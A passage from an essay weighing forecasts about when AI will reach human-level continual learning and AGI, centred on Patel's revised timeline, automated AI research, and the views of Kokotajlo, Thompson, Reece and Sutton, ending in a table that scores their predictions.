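Five months later, Patel (2026) shortened his forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He wrote that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

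Patel bases the new date on AI automating AI research, not on AI having learned to learn on the job. Anthropic had reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Patel points to mathematics, where AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask profound questions. He thinks AI research suits such a system even better, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mostly wants a training method that measurably works.

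In the follow-up on 24 November, Patel repeated that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He said GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". He expects narrow automated researchers to make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and the models that follow to be general in the way people are. So he expects automated AI research to produce continual learning, not to have to wait for it.

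Patel's own team's use of AI shows how far it still has to go. In a sponsor's message in September, he said the team used an assistant called Grok Bot to suggest edits based on a file of his preferences and to pick clips for him to review. An advertisement is poor evidence of the tool's quality, but the tool it describes helps a human editor rather than replacing one.

In December 2025, Patel wrote that automated researchers were very unlikely to solve continual learning and that other gaps would still hold AI back in 2030. He later reversed both views, and called his new forecast a wild claim that he hadn't believed a couple of months earlier.

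He made a good objection to his November essay in his June one, where he argued that AI improves slowly at anything it can't practise thousands of times under identical conditions, even when success is easy to check. Much AI research can be practised this way, since a company can train many small models and compare how well each predicts unseen text. But each trial of learning a job over six months takes six months, so research on that kind of learning can't be repeated often enough.

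Automated researchers could use a quicker substitute, and in the follow-up Patel suggests measuring how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. He says people are much better at this than current AI. But Astra had already scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games with a harness that kept its reasoning, and 62.7% without one. If a model can learn simple games that efficiently and still can't edit Patel's videos, a method that raises its score on the games may do little for its editing. Cindy Wu raised a broader form of this objection on X, arguing that most of the work in making AGI is turning vague goals into something a machine can measure.

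Daniel Kokotajlo has long expected automated research to come first. In the November debate that Patel hosted, he said companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that limits such as the need for enormous amounts of data would then "melt away". Ege Erdil doubted that better software alone could drive such rapid progress while the supply of computers and data stayed roughly fixed, and gave it a 10% to 20% chance of happening over the next three years.

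A forecaster can combine these views. Suppose she gives automated AI research a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. If it does, she thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will learn as well as people by 2030, and if it doesn't, a 20% chance. Her overall estimate for human-level learning by 2030 is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5,

or 50%. If she agreed with Erdil and gave automated research only 15%, the figure would be 29%. If AGI needs human-level learning, her estimate for AGI by 2030 can't exceed these numbers. Continual learning therefore still limits the date of AGI, but most of the difference between the two estimates comes from a disagreement about AI research.

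### Is good memory as good as learning?

On 8 September, five days after OpenAI released Astra and its president said AGI had arrived, Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, disagreed. Reece quotes him as writing that "AGI is AI that learns continuously" and that current language models don't. Taken literally, this makes continual learning sufficient for AGI, so a spam filter that updates whenever someone marks a message would qualify. Thompson presumably meant that continual learning is necessary. He and OpenAI could then agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

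Reece accepted Thompson's definition but thought memory had become so good that it was "almost indistinguishable from learning". He was impressed by how much Codex remembered about his work. He may well be right for programmers who mostly need an assistant to remember where things are and how they like things done.

But a mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts also learns the next one faster. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* says language models are weakest at this kind of cumulative learning. Notes can tell an AI what happened last month, but Reece's experience doesn't show that his hundredth correction was easier to learn from than his first. The essay also allows that AI may not need continual learning for any particular goal, since models have apparently made discoveries in mathematics without it.

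Sutton thinks the phrase "continual learning" reflects the field's confusion, because all natural learning is continual. He wants agents that learn constantly from their own experience, and argues that the world is too big for any model to finish learning about it in advance. This is a good reason for an AI to keep updating its beliefs, but not a reason to think the updates must go into its weights, since it can also update its notes. Sutton has founded a company to build such agents, so he has a stake in the answer, but the agents could also provide the evidence he needs.

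John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who took part in the September discussion, said that people are amazed by each new model and call it AGI, but that after about a month it starts to feel dumb. This fits Sutton's complaint, since we would expect the same reaction to a worker who arrives with impressive skills and never improves. But we would also expect it if people got used to the model and began giving it harder work.

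These people reach three different verdicts, and each could turn out to be wrong.

| Verdict | Who holds it | Main evidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workarounds are closing the gap | Reece | AI systems now use saved notes, and some improve measurably with experience | After six months on a job, an AI with excellent notes has improved much less than a person |
| The gap remains | Thompson, Sutton and Patel | The best system got a quarter of the available improvement, and GPT-6 can't replace Patel's editor | A current model learns a new job as well as a person does |
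| The gap no longer decides when AGI arrives | Patel and Kokotajlo | AI does a fast-growing share of AI research | AI automates AI research, but years later it still can't learn a job |

Patel appears twice because the second verdict is about today's models and the third is about how soon they will improve. He still believes that AI lacks the ability and needs it to do whole jobs, but he no longer claims that AI will take a long time to gain it. Reece mainly disputes that AI lacks the ability.

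### Who changed a standard and who changed a forecast?

Patel changed his forecast but kept his standard. The video editor that GPT-6 can't replace in November 2026 is the same example he used for his 2032 bet. Kokotajlo kept his argument and moved his dates earlier. In 2025 he expected superhuman AI programmers in early 2028, and he now thinks AI research as a whole will probably be automated before then.

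Sutton changed neither. Thompson and Reece are harder to classify because their quotations don't include an earlier standard for comparison. Thompson's definition did, however, come suspiciously soon after OpenAI's announcement.

Most of the original forecasts can't be settled yet.

| Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Douglas: solved satisfyingly in 2026 | Probably wrong, though he set no test |
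| Patel: companies will probably release something called continual learning in 2026 | ChatGPT's new memory fits the description but not the name |
| Patel: even odds that AI can do a small firm's taxes by 2028 | Open |
| Patel: even odds that AI can learn any white-collar job by 2032 | Open, but his new forecast implies an earlier date |
| Patel: other gaps will still hold AI back in 2030 | Open, but he no longer expects it |
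| Kokotajlo: 50% chance of continual learning by the end of 2028 | Open |
| Amodei: "good chance" of a solution within one or two years of February 2026 | Open until early 2028 |
| Amodei: about 50% chance of an AI video editor as good as a human by early 2029 | Open, and not yet true according to Patel |
| Greenblatt: AI will automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people | Open, but events are moving his way |
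| Sutskever: a system that learns as well as a person between about 2030 and 2045 | Open |
| Byrnes: textbooks in the context window can't replace learning in the weights | Open, with no agreed test |

A fair scorer should count both Patel's earlier forecasts and those he made after changing his mind. If AI can do all knowledge work in 2030, his November 2026 forecast will have been right and his December 2025 forecast wrong.
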